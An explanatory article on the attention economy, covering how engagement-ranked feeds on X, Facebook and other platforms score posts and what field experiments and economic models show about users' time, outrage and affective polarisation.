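# The attention economy: how engagement-driven feeds affect users' autonomy, outrage and political polarisation

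## What is the attention economy, and what is it accused of?

The attention economy is the market in which people get media or services in exchange for their attention, which the provider then sells to advertisers. Its best-known products today are social media and video platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Each shows its users a feed, a personalised stream of posts or videos. A recommender system, software that predicts how a user will respond to each item, chooses what goes into the feed. It mostly predicts engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Critics say this arrangement weakens people's control over their own time, rewards anger, and makes political opponents dislike each other more.

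### Scarce attention and the people who buy it

The idea behind the attention economy is older than the web. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, set it out in a 1971 essay on how organisations should handle information. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints long extracts. Simon argued that information uses up attention as rabbits use up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". When information is plentiful, the hard part is deciding what deserves attention.

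Simon also argued that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it. He suggested that friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions. He argued that a machine relieves the shortage of attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out.

A recommender system passes that test easily, since it picks a short list from far more posts than anyone could read. But Simon was writing about managers, whose organisation pays for their time and so has good reason to save it. A platform funded by advertising benefits when users stay longer, because it can show them more advertisements.

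That interest predates computers. In the 1830s *The New York Sun* moved from subscriptions to advertising as its main source of revenue. Readers got cheap news, and advertisers paid to reach them. Commercial radio and television later used the same model. An objection specific to feeds therefore has to rest on a feature that the *Sun* lacked.

Some features of platforms may be new. The *Sun* printed one edition for everybody, and its editor could only guess which stories had sold it. A platform gives each user a different selection of items, records what the user does with each one, and uses that record to choose the next. The feed has no end and, since most people carry a phone, is within reach all day. Notifications can also prompt users to return to it.

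Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported that advertising brought in $59.36 billion of its $60.80 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly 98%. Its advertising revenue for the quarter came to about $16.50 for each of the 3.6 billion people who used its apps on an average day in June. Meta delivered 14% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each, which together account for the 27% growth in its advertising revenue. When people spend more time in its apps, a company can show them more advertisements. It can also increase revenue by showing more advertisements in the same amount of time, or by targeting them better and charging more.

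### How many people use feeds

DataReportal's *Digital 2026* counts 5.66 billion active social media "user identities" in October 2025, equal to 68.7% of the world's population. It uses the word "identities" because the count is based on the advertising reach that platforms publish, which includes some duplicate and false accounts. In several countries, the count exceeds the adult population. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported in October that Meta's own total had since risen to 3.64 billion daily users, but that figure includes people who only send messages.

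Time spent on platforms is harder to measure than the number of accounts. In survey data that DataReportal cites from 54 large economies, online adults reported spending 18 hours and 36 minutes a week on social and video platforms, roughly 16% of their waking hours. Women aged 16 to 24 reported almost 26 hours. These totals include YouTube, which some people visit only to watch a particular video.

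Many people also get their news this way. According to Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which averages surveys from 48 countries and territories, 54% of people get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps. This is the first year in which the platforms have led, because use of the other two sources fell while use of the platforms changed little. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) gives the 2021 figures from the same series as 56% for the platforms and 63% or 64% for each of the other two. People have become more dependent on the platforms, however, with 30% now calling them their main source of news, up from 22% five years ago.

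In the United States, 59% of adults get news from social media at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), which draws on an August survey of 5,166 people. 40% of adults regularly get news on Facebook, more than on any other social media site. The share who regularly get news on TikTok rose from 3% in 2020 to 20%.

### Three charges, not one

Critics make at least three claims about the attention economy, and each could be true while the others are false. They often combine these claims, as if a single mechanism produced a single harm.

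One charge is that feeds take up time and attention that users would rather spend on other things. Hours of use alone do not prove this. Someone who spends 18 hours a week on videos and is glad of it has lost nothing by their own standards, so the evidence has to compare what people do with what they want to do. The moral version of the charge is that feeds also damage autonomy in this way, meaning a person's capacity to set their own goals and act on reasons they accept as their own.

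Another accusation is that feeds amplify moral outrage, meaning anger at a perceived moral wrong, joined with blame of whoever did it. Feeds are said to show users more outrage than some other way of ordering posts would, and to reward the people who write it with likes and shares. The comparison with another ordering is needed because people were furious about politics long before anyone ranked their posts, so an angry feed might only reflect angry users.

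The charge of polarisation is that feeds make people feel more hostile toward the other political side than they otherwise would.

A feed of cooking videos could take up a user's whole evening without mentioning politics. A user could scroll past furious posts every day and feel no differently about the other party. Voters could grow more hostile to each other because of cable television or what the parties do, even if their feeds had no effect. So an experiment in which a new feed cuts the time people spend on it provides no evidence about polarisation unless the researchers also measured polarisation.

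Governments have also complained about social media's effects on teenagers' mental health. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over these effects, as Veiga reported. The dispute overlaps with the accusation about users' time where it concerns compulsive use, but depression and anxiety are separate outcomes that need their own evidence.

### What polarisation means and how researchers measure it

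Feeds are accused mainly of increasing affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Ideological polarisation is the distance between the policies that the two sides favour. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, argue that the two are largely distinct. Political scientists still dispute whether ordinary Americans have moved apart on policy, but the growth of dislike between the parties is well documented. In some settings, dislike has grown while policy differences shrank.

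The usual instrument is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), on which 50 means neither. A Democrat who gives the Democratic Party 70 and the Republican Party 25 has a gap of 45 degrees. Averaging such gaps over a national sample gives a score for the country. University of Arizona's *Affective Polarization* reports these averages from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey:

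| Year | Own party | Other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 70.7 | 48.0 | 22.7 |
| 2024 | 70.1 | 20.6 | 49.5 |

The gap more than doubled, entirely because Americans rate the other side more coldly. They like their own party no better than they did in 1978. A single score can therefore mislead, so many researchers also report out-group animosity, the hostility toward the other side.

Some of the fall from 48.0 to 20.6 is probably an artefact of a change in survey method. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) separates respondents who spoke to an interviewer from those who filled in the survey alone, an option added only in later years. Those who answered alone rated the other party 6 to 8 degrees lower, presumably because they felt less need to be polite. Among people who spoke to an interviewer, the average still fell 22 degrees,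 from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024, so the trend is real but less steep.

Good Authority also cautions against reading the numbers as hatred, because respondents rate warmth and coldness, and someone rating "the Republican Party" may be thinking of its leaders rather than a neighbour. That seems right about the thermometer, but partisan feeling also affects how people treat ordinary members of the other party. In an experiment that Iyengar and colleagues describe, participants chose which of two high-school students should get a college scholarship. About 80% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the applicant from their own party. Even when the other party's applicant had clearly better grades (an average of 4.0 against 3.5), the chance of a participant choosing that applicant never rose above 30%.

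### Why correlation settles little

If a survey finds that heavy users of social media have wider thermometer gaps, the feeds may have widened them. It is just as possible that people who already despise the other party seek out political posts, or that a strong interest in politics causes both the heavy use and the dislike. Iyengar and colleagues raise this problem for partisan television news, whose keenest viewers were more polarised to begin with.

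Comparisons across the whole population have not resolved the question either. The same review cites two studies. Levi Boxell and co-authors found that affective polarisation had grown most among the Americans least likely to use the internet and social media, which is hard to explain if feeds caused most of the trend. To separate the effect of internet access from that of people's politics, Yphtach Lelkes and co-authors used differences in state right-of-way laws, which affect how easily companies can lay cable. They found that better access went with slightly more polarisation. In 2019 the reviewers thought it was too early to assign the internet a definite role.

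Feeds also cannot have started the decline in ratings of the other party. Those ratings fell especially fast after 1990, and Friendster, the first social network to catch on widely, opened only in 2003. Feeds could still have prolonged the decline or sped it up, and national averages cannot show what would have happened without them.

### Reading a field experiment

A randomised field experiment avoids the problem. Researchers recruit real users, change the feed for a randomly chosen group, leave the rest as they were, and measure both groups afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, temperament, political interest and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the change caused the difference. "Field" means that participants use the actual platform in their daily lives, not a mock-up in a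 laboratory.

What researchers can conclude from an experiment depends heavily on what they changed. Some pay people to leave a platform for a few weeks. Others switch people to a chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first, or rerank the posts in the existing feed. Leaving Facebook removes friends, groups, advertisements and news along with the ranking, so the result reflects the platform as a whole and is weak evidence about its algorithm.

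Researchers usually express results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome, because this puts thermometer degrees, minutes and questionnaire scores on a common scale. In an invented example, ratings of the other party have an SD of 20 degrees and a new feed raises the average from 26 to 28. The effect is 2 divided by 20, or 0.1 SD. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the untreated group to about its 54th percentile, which sounds tiny. But the interview averages above fell by about half a degree a year, so the same 2 degrees would undo roughly four years of the national decline. Both descriptions are accurate, and when a report gives only one, it helps to work out the other.

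Detecting small effects also requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD at the usual threshold of statistical significance, a simple experiment needs nearly 1,600 people in each group. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many. So if a study of 200 people finds no effect on polarisation, it rules out only a large effect.

Even a large and careful experiment can miss some of the harm that feeds may do. It changes the feeds of thousands of people for some weeks, while everyone else's stay the same. Politicians, journalists and friends still write for the ordinary ranking, and the participants still read what they write. If feeds do their damage slowly, or by changing what people write, both the treated and untreated groups will have suffered it, and comparing them will not reveal it.

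## How does a feed decide what to show?

Most large platforms build a feed in four steps. They gather a pool of candidate posts, predict how the user would react to each, combine the predictions into a score, then filter the ranked list and mix in advertisements. Outsiders can follow these steps most closely on X, formerly Twitter, because it has published much of its code.

### From thousands of posts to a few dozen

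*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post's path through the code that X released in September 2025. X's default feed, For You, begins with about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 other sources, which search for strangers' posts that fit the user's interests and past behaviour. The software then discards duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything more than 48 hours old.

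Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this user is to like, reply to or repost each remaining post, along with a dozen other reactions. Nobody writes a rule that a given user enjoys football or can't resist an argument about parking. The model learns such patterns from records of what users did with earlier posts. The system then combines the 15 probabilities into one number:

**score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)**

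The model learns the probability of each reaction, and the company decides which reactions to seek more of by choosing their weights. According to an internal document described in Ben Smith's *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), TikTok has used a similar formula based mainly on likes, comments and playing time. This kind of formula scores each post by the immediate reactions it is likely to get, although some recommenders optimise over many successive recommendations.

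X adjusts the score before using it. With the default settings in the 2025 code, a post from someone the user does not follow keeps 75% of its score, and a reply from someone they do not follow keeps 56%. Filters can also remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as spam, gore, violence or adult content. Finally, the software inserts advertisements, suggested accounts and other items among the ranked posts.

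### How an argument beats a popular post

Twitter published its weights in spring 2023, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that no major platform had done so before. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet (now called a repost) 1.0 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75.

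Suppose the candidates include a photograph of a neighbour's garden and a complaint about cyclists. With invented probabilities for one user, the 2023 weights give:

| Predicted action | Weight | Garden photograph | Complaint about cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% → 0.100 | 5% → 0.025 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 2% → 0.020 | 1% → 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% → 0.135 | 6% → 0.810 |
| **Score** | | **0.255** | **0.845** |

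The user is four times as likely to like the garden post as the complaint, but the complaint scores more than three times as high, so it appears first. Angry and friendly replies count equally towards the score.

The example leaves out the negative weights. Twitter gave a weight of −74 to the chance that a user would ask to see less of something, or mute or block its author. If the model put that chance at 1% for the complaint, the complaint's score would fall by 0.74 to 0.105, which is lower than the garden post's score. Any chance above about 0.8% would be enough to rank the complaint below the garden post. The formula can therefore demote posts that make people angry, if those people tend to press "not interested". Users who reply to such posts and never press it will be shown more arguments.

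The weights multiply the predicted chance that one viewer will like a post or reply to it. They don't count reactions the post has already received, so one reply does not equal 27 likes. Replies are much rarer than likes, so they need a larger weight to affect the ranking. If replies had the same weight as likes in the example, the complaint's 6% chance of a reply would add only 0.03 to its score. A large weight on replies can still favour arguments, but it doesn't prove that the company prefers them.

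### What X has published since

For three years, outsiders had little more than the 2023 numbers to work with. The 2025 code contained 30 ranking weights, all defaulting to zero because X set the real values elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could tell which reactions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X published a rewritten system built on Grok's architecture in January 2026. X added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Russian for "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like").

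| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 (20 for original posts where user and author follow each other) |
| Copying the link | none | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (shared with muting and blocking) | −43.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. The system picks 50 posts and shows 35, keeping the other 15 in reserve because a later check will remove some posts. It also lowers the scores of an author's posts after the first, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%.

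X raised the reply weight for mutual followers in response to ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to ragebait, because angry replies led to more of the same content. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces his post. Bier described the July change as a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, but JOPR explains that the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, making it four times as large. Bier also estimated that the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, a claim separate from researchers' measurements of how far ranking amplifies angry posts.

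X keeps changing the weights. Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72. X had also begun labelling posts that try to attract replies. According to its documentation, predicted replies do not count towards a labelled post's ranking, though Mick could not find the final switch for this rule in the public code.

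X now adds 0.004 to a post's score for every second it expects a user to spend on it, so 125 expected seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty did in August. This change goes against the advice Narayanan gave in 2023. He was glad that Twitter's formula seemed to ignore how long people paused on a post, since people stare at things they would never choose to like or share. In October Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long users view a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

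Even if X published its complete code, outsiders could not confirm that the platform runs it. Narayanan also argues that the training data matter much more than the code, because the model learns patterns of behaviour from the data.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook is the best-documented case of a company changing the weights in its feed ranking and then studying the results. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and relatives, over passive viewing. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

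Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021 suggest another motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave. The new system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment, and thirty for a substantial comment, then adjusted the total for how closely the people were connected.

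Publishers and politicians noticed the effects of Facebook's new ranking. The chief executive of BuzzFeed, a news and entertainment site, complained to Facebook that divisive material was doing best. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. This is the party's own account, and parties have other reasons to attack each other. If it is accurate, the new ranking changed what the party posted and therefore what everyone in Poland could read, including people whom an experiment might have kept on the old ranking as a comparison group.

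Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They proposed removing the part of the score that predicted whether a post would set off long chains of comments and reshares. Facebook did this for political and health posts in 2020. According to a staff memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if that would significantly reduce "meaningful social interactions", a measure that critics inside the company distrusted.

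The documents also describe a fix that did not reduce activity. *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook had counted an angry-face reaction as five likes, even though its own researchers found that posts attracting that reaction were especially likely to contain misinformation. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were as active as before, so the extra weight seems to have caused harm without increasing activity.

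Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and the American thermometer ratings do show this. The documents are good evidence that the weights affected which posts people saw, and weaker evidence that they affected what parties chose to write. They don't show that the 2018 change made users more hostile.

### Why companies also use other signals

Companies rank by engagement because it brings users back. Cunningham, an economist who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, writes in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that experiments consistently show users spending substantially more time on the platform when their feed is ranked by engagement instead of chronologically. Users with ranked feeds are also more likely to remain active in the long run, which companies call retention.

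However, the ranking that gets the most clicks this week is not necessarily the best for retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Cunningham and nine co-authors, is based on a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. It reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, and evidence that adding other signals can increase it further. These signals include scores for the quality of a post, surveys that ask users about particular posts, and approval from varied groups of users, an idea related to bridging-based ranking.

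This explains why a company trying to make money might accept less engagement in the short term. A misleading headline gets a click today but may make the reader a little less inclined to return. The company can see the click at once, but it can detect the lost visits only by running an experiment for months. Facebook's analysts describe an example in *Notifications: Why Less Is More* (2022). When Facebook sent people fewer notifications, visits fell at first, but over about a year they recovered and then rose. A team that judged the test after two weeks would have abandoned it, and Cunningham notes that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement.

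Surveys are harder to use than clicks because few people answer them. The usual solution is to train a model to predict how each user would answer about each post, then add that prediction to the score. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day Meta asks a random sample of users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. It corrects for differences between users who answer and those who don't, then uses the answers to train a small model that works alongside the main one. The survey question covers only interests, and a video can match a user's interests even when they would rather be asleep than watching it.

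Practitioners writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argue that companies don't rank for engagement alone, because a firm that wants its platform to last must also look after the quality of people's experience. The facts about Reels and X's negative weights partly support this. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, found that the use of surveys in recommendations was "far from pervasive". The workshop's evidence also comes largely from people who built these systems, and retention is still a measure of what benefits the company. The participants reported that changes to ranking rarely affected satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect.

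### Features that hold attention

The order of posts is only part of what keeps people using a platform. Critics also point to four interface features: autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and unpredictable rewards. The evidence that these features have this effect is uneven.

Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes. Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, studied 76 American Netflix users and had some of them turn autoplay off. Those users watched less each day, in shorter sessions. This is direct evidence that the default setting affects how much people watch, but the sample was small. Netflix also mostly shows long programmes, so the effect may differ on an app with twenty-second clips.

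Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom, removing the stopping point that the end of a page once provided. In the closest experiment, *"I Don't Even Remember What I Read"* (Baughan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), 43 people used a modified Twitter app whose features included labels marking where they had already read, custom lists of accounts and reminders about time. These features reduced the mindless absorption that people reported while scrolling. That fits the idea that stopping points help, but the experiment changed several things at once and does not show how many minutes infinite scroll adds to a session. Some participants also described becoming absorbed as a welcome break.

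Notifications prompt some visits, but they may matter less than people assume. Heitmayer and Lahlou (2021), in *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?*, had 37 people wear small cameras and examined 1,130 occasions on which the participants used their phones. The participants began 89% of these without a notification. Notifications may have helped form the habit of checking, but recordings over a few days could not show this. Facebook's own test suggests that sending more notifications can eventually reduce visits.

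The argument about unpredictable rewards comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments on animals. Animals that received food after an unpredictable number of pecks or lever presses kept responding at high rates, and for a long time after the food stopped. Critics compare refreshing a feed to playing a slot machine, since either may bring something good or nothing. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A Computational Reward Learning Account of Social Media Engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people and found that they posted more quickly when likes came at a higher rate. The researchers got the same result in an experiment where they controlled the likes. So people respond to social rewards much as animals respond to food. But the study varied how many likes people received for posting, not how unpredictable the rewards were for someone scrolling.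 To test the slot-machine claim, researchers would have to show two groups the same mix of good and dull posts, with the good ones arriving at regular intervals for one group and unpredictably for the other.

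## Does engagement show what people want?

Economists distinguish between revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked. *It's time to rethink the assumptions that guide the design of tech*, an article by economists in Tech Policy Press, argues that technology companies implicitly rely on revealed preference whenever they judge a product by clicks or viewing time. By that reasoning, people who keep scrolling must be getting something out of it.

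The case that engagement shows what people want is stronger than critics usually allow. Nobody has to open TikTok, and when people say what they want, they often describe the person they would like to be. A company that relied on their answers might build a feed of documentaries that nobody watched. Ben Thompson, a business analyst quoted in Krycho's *Revealed and Stated Preferences*, calls what users do a "far more powerful indicator" than what they say.

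Users also put a high price on access. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion of value a year beyond anything they pay for it.

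According to *Understanding online choices, preferences and welfare*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, what people choose online may be a poor guide to what they prefer and to what makes them better off. This defence treats all three as the same.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may want more, or may hope the host will move it somewhere else. The host can't tell which by looking at the bowl. If it held salad, refilling it would be fine.

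Their model applies this to a feed. A reflective self decides whether to open the app and gets value from posts until it has had enough. An impulsive self reacts to each post as it comes. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one, even if the reflective self would rather stop. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
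- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The user first sees an average of 1/(1 − q) posts, each worth v − W to them. They have then had enough, but stay for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs them W. Adding the phases together gives:

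**posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app. With W set at 1 and invented values for the rest, the formulas give:

| Feed | v | q | p | Posts viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Better posts | 3.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 41 |
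| More moreish posts | 3 | 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 10 |
| Longest possible visits | 3 | 0.90 | 0.952 | 30 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 3 | 0.90 | 0.960 | 0 | 0 |

A visit doubles in length to 20 posts whether the posts become better or more moreish, but its value roughly doubles in the first case and halves in the second. A company that measures only time on the platform can't tell the two cases apart.

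If the company keeps making posts more moreish, visits grow longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, visits are longest at the point where the user gets nothing out of them. Their model assumes that the company wants its users to be as well off as possible but mistakenly infers what they want from their behaviour.

Companies also track retention, but that would not solve the problem for this one user, who keeps coming back while the value of a visit falls from 20 almost to zero. Retention works better across a population, because some people will give up sooner than others. It is a warning sign if visits get longer while the number of visitors falls.

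Engagement is a good guide to what users want when no post strongly tempts them to keep scrolling and all posts have about the same value. Maximising time spent then gives users nearly the best feed available. The posts need to be similar in value because worse posts can also make visits longer, as when someone has to sit through a series of instructional videos to learn what one short video could have taught them.

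Moreish posts can also be more enjoyable. Suppose that in the example v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The best feed for the user then has a p of about 0.68. They see 12 posts, regret about two, and get a net value of nearly 25, compared with 20 from a feed with no regretted posts. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore advise platforms to use regret as a clue to how moreish their content is, and warn against simply minimising it.

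### Stated values and the feed on X

The model shows that engagement can mislead a company, but not whether it does on any actual platform. Testing that requires a measure of what users want that doesn't come from their clicks. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used people's own accounts of their values.

In September and October 2024, a group of 715 American X users reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature. They also installed a browser extension that collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their For You feed. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. Epstein and colleagues then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach For You, and compared the result with the values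 each user had reported. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the posts of accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values that X's ranking amplified. People had chosen accounts that roughly suited them, and the ranking tended to pick out the posts that suited them less. The negative correlation is weak, but a system meant to find what users like should produce a positive one.

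The researchers also recorded what users did in the 24 hours after their feeds were collected:

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, therefore overstates the finding when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but Twitter's 2023 formula weighted them far more heavily than likes. Epstein and colleagues suspect that when Democrats reply to posts they object to, the ranking shows them more such posts.

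The researchers did not test that explanation causally, and they had little data on replies. Their analysis of personal reactions covers 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were about 65. The gap between the parties is better supported because it appeared again in a second study, where the correlation for amplified values was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The cause of the gap is unknown. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that X may carry more right-wing content, or Democrats may be more inclined to answer posts they disagree with. The figures describe the feed in 2024, before X changed how it ranks posts.

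A more basic objection is that someone who values caring and argues with a cruel post is acting on that value, even though the post expresses the opposite. A questionnaire about values also doesn't measure what people want from X, since a user may care deeply about nature and still open the app for the politics.

Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users directly about posts in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Users only slightly preferred the posts in their engagement-ranked feed to those in a chronological one, and were less likely to prefer the political posts in the engagement-ranked feed. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people rank posts by the values they wanted to see, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones.

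### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how many minutes people would cut from their social media use if they could. They ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. An app on the participants' phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The results for "social media" cover all six, so they include some time unrelated to feeds.

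To measure habit, the economists paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Using the apps less for a while had reduced their wish to use them later.

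To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most participants could not override it immediately. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Participants' use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they gave up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for another three weeks.

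That payment is a problem for anyone who judges what people want only by their behaviour. A person who always scrolls exactly as much as they want has no reason to pay for a lock on their own phone. Someone who sets a limit and then breaks it has made two conflicting choices, and revealed preference gives no rule for deciding which one shows what they want.

Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. They get from 22 minutes to 48 with a model of habit:

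**next period's habit = ρ × (current habit + current use)**

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of a habit carries over from one three-week period to the next. The model also includes a term for temptation, which leads people to use the apps more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott and colleagues assume that the time limits removed all of this temptation, so they put its direct effect at 22 minutes. But the extra use also strengthens the habit, which raises use in the next period and strengthens the habit again. They estimate the size of this effect partly from how use recovered after the payments. When they remove temptation from the model, use eventually settles 48 minutes lower.

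The experiment measured a 16% reduction, and the 31% is a projection. The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, perhaps because participants lost some motivation, whereas fading habits alone should have made it grow. The researchers also guided participants through setting limits, and just offering them the tool would probably have had a smaller effect. Other assumptions make the estimate too low, however. The limits may not have removed all temptation, and adjusting the sample to resemble the American population raises the figure. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms.

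People differ widely from the average. In their later brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

Overuse also doesn't make a product harmful on balance. The same brief puts the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across all American social media users, well below the lowest estimate of what one platform is worth to them. Participants paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a well-being index, mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change detectably.

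Neither treatment altered the order of anyone's feed, so the experiment can't show how much of the overuse comes from engagement-based ranking. A chronological feed can be hard to put down too. Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones by asking whether users would keep them if they could choose in advance.

### Paying for everyone to leave

The students who wanted $55 to give up TikTok for a month may have had perfect self-control. That was their price for leaving while their friends stayed. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore also asked how much students would want if the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate too. They then asked whether students would pay, or want to be paid, to have everyone's account deactivated, including their own.

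| Average value users put on four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If only they leave | $55 | $47 |
| If the researchers ask the other students to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| If they and all participating students leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean that the average user would pay for everyone to leave. Some 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for this. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product even though they would be better off if nobody did.

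A student can value being on TikTok and still prefer a campus without it, because a popular app can make life worse for people who don't use it. The value of joining is how much better it is to be on TikTok with everyone else than to be the only one left out. If joining is worth $55 to a student, and being on TikTok with everyone else is $24 worse than a campus without it, then being the only one left out is $79 worse. The student joins to avoid the larger loss. A time limit would not help, and a company that measures retention would count the student as a satisfied customer.

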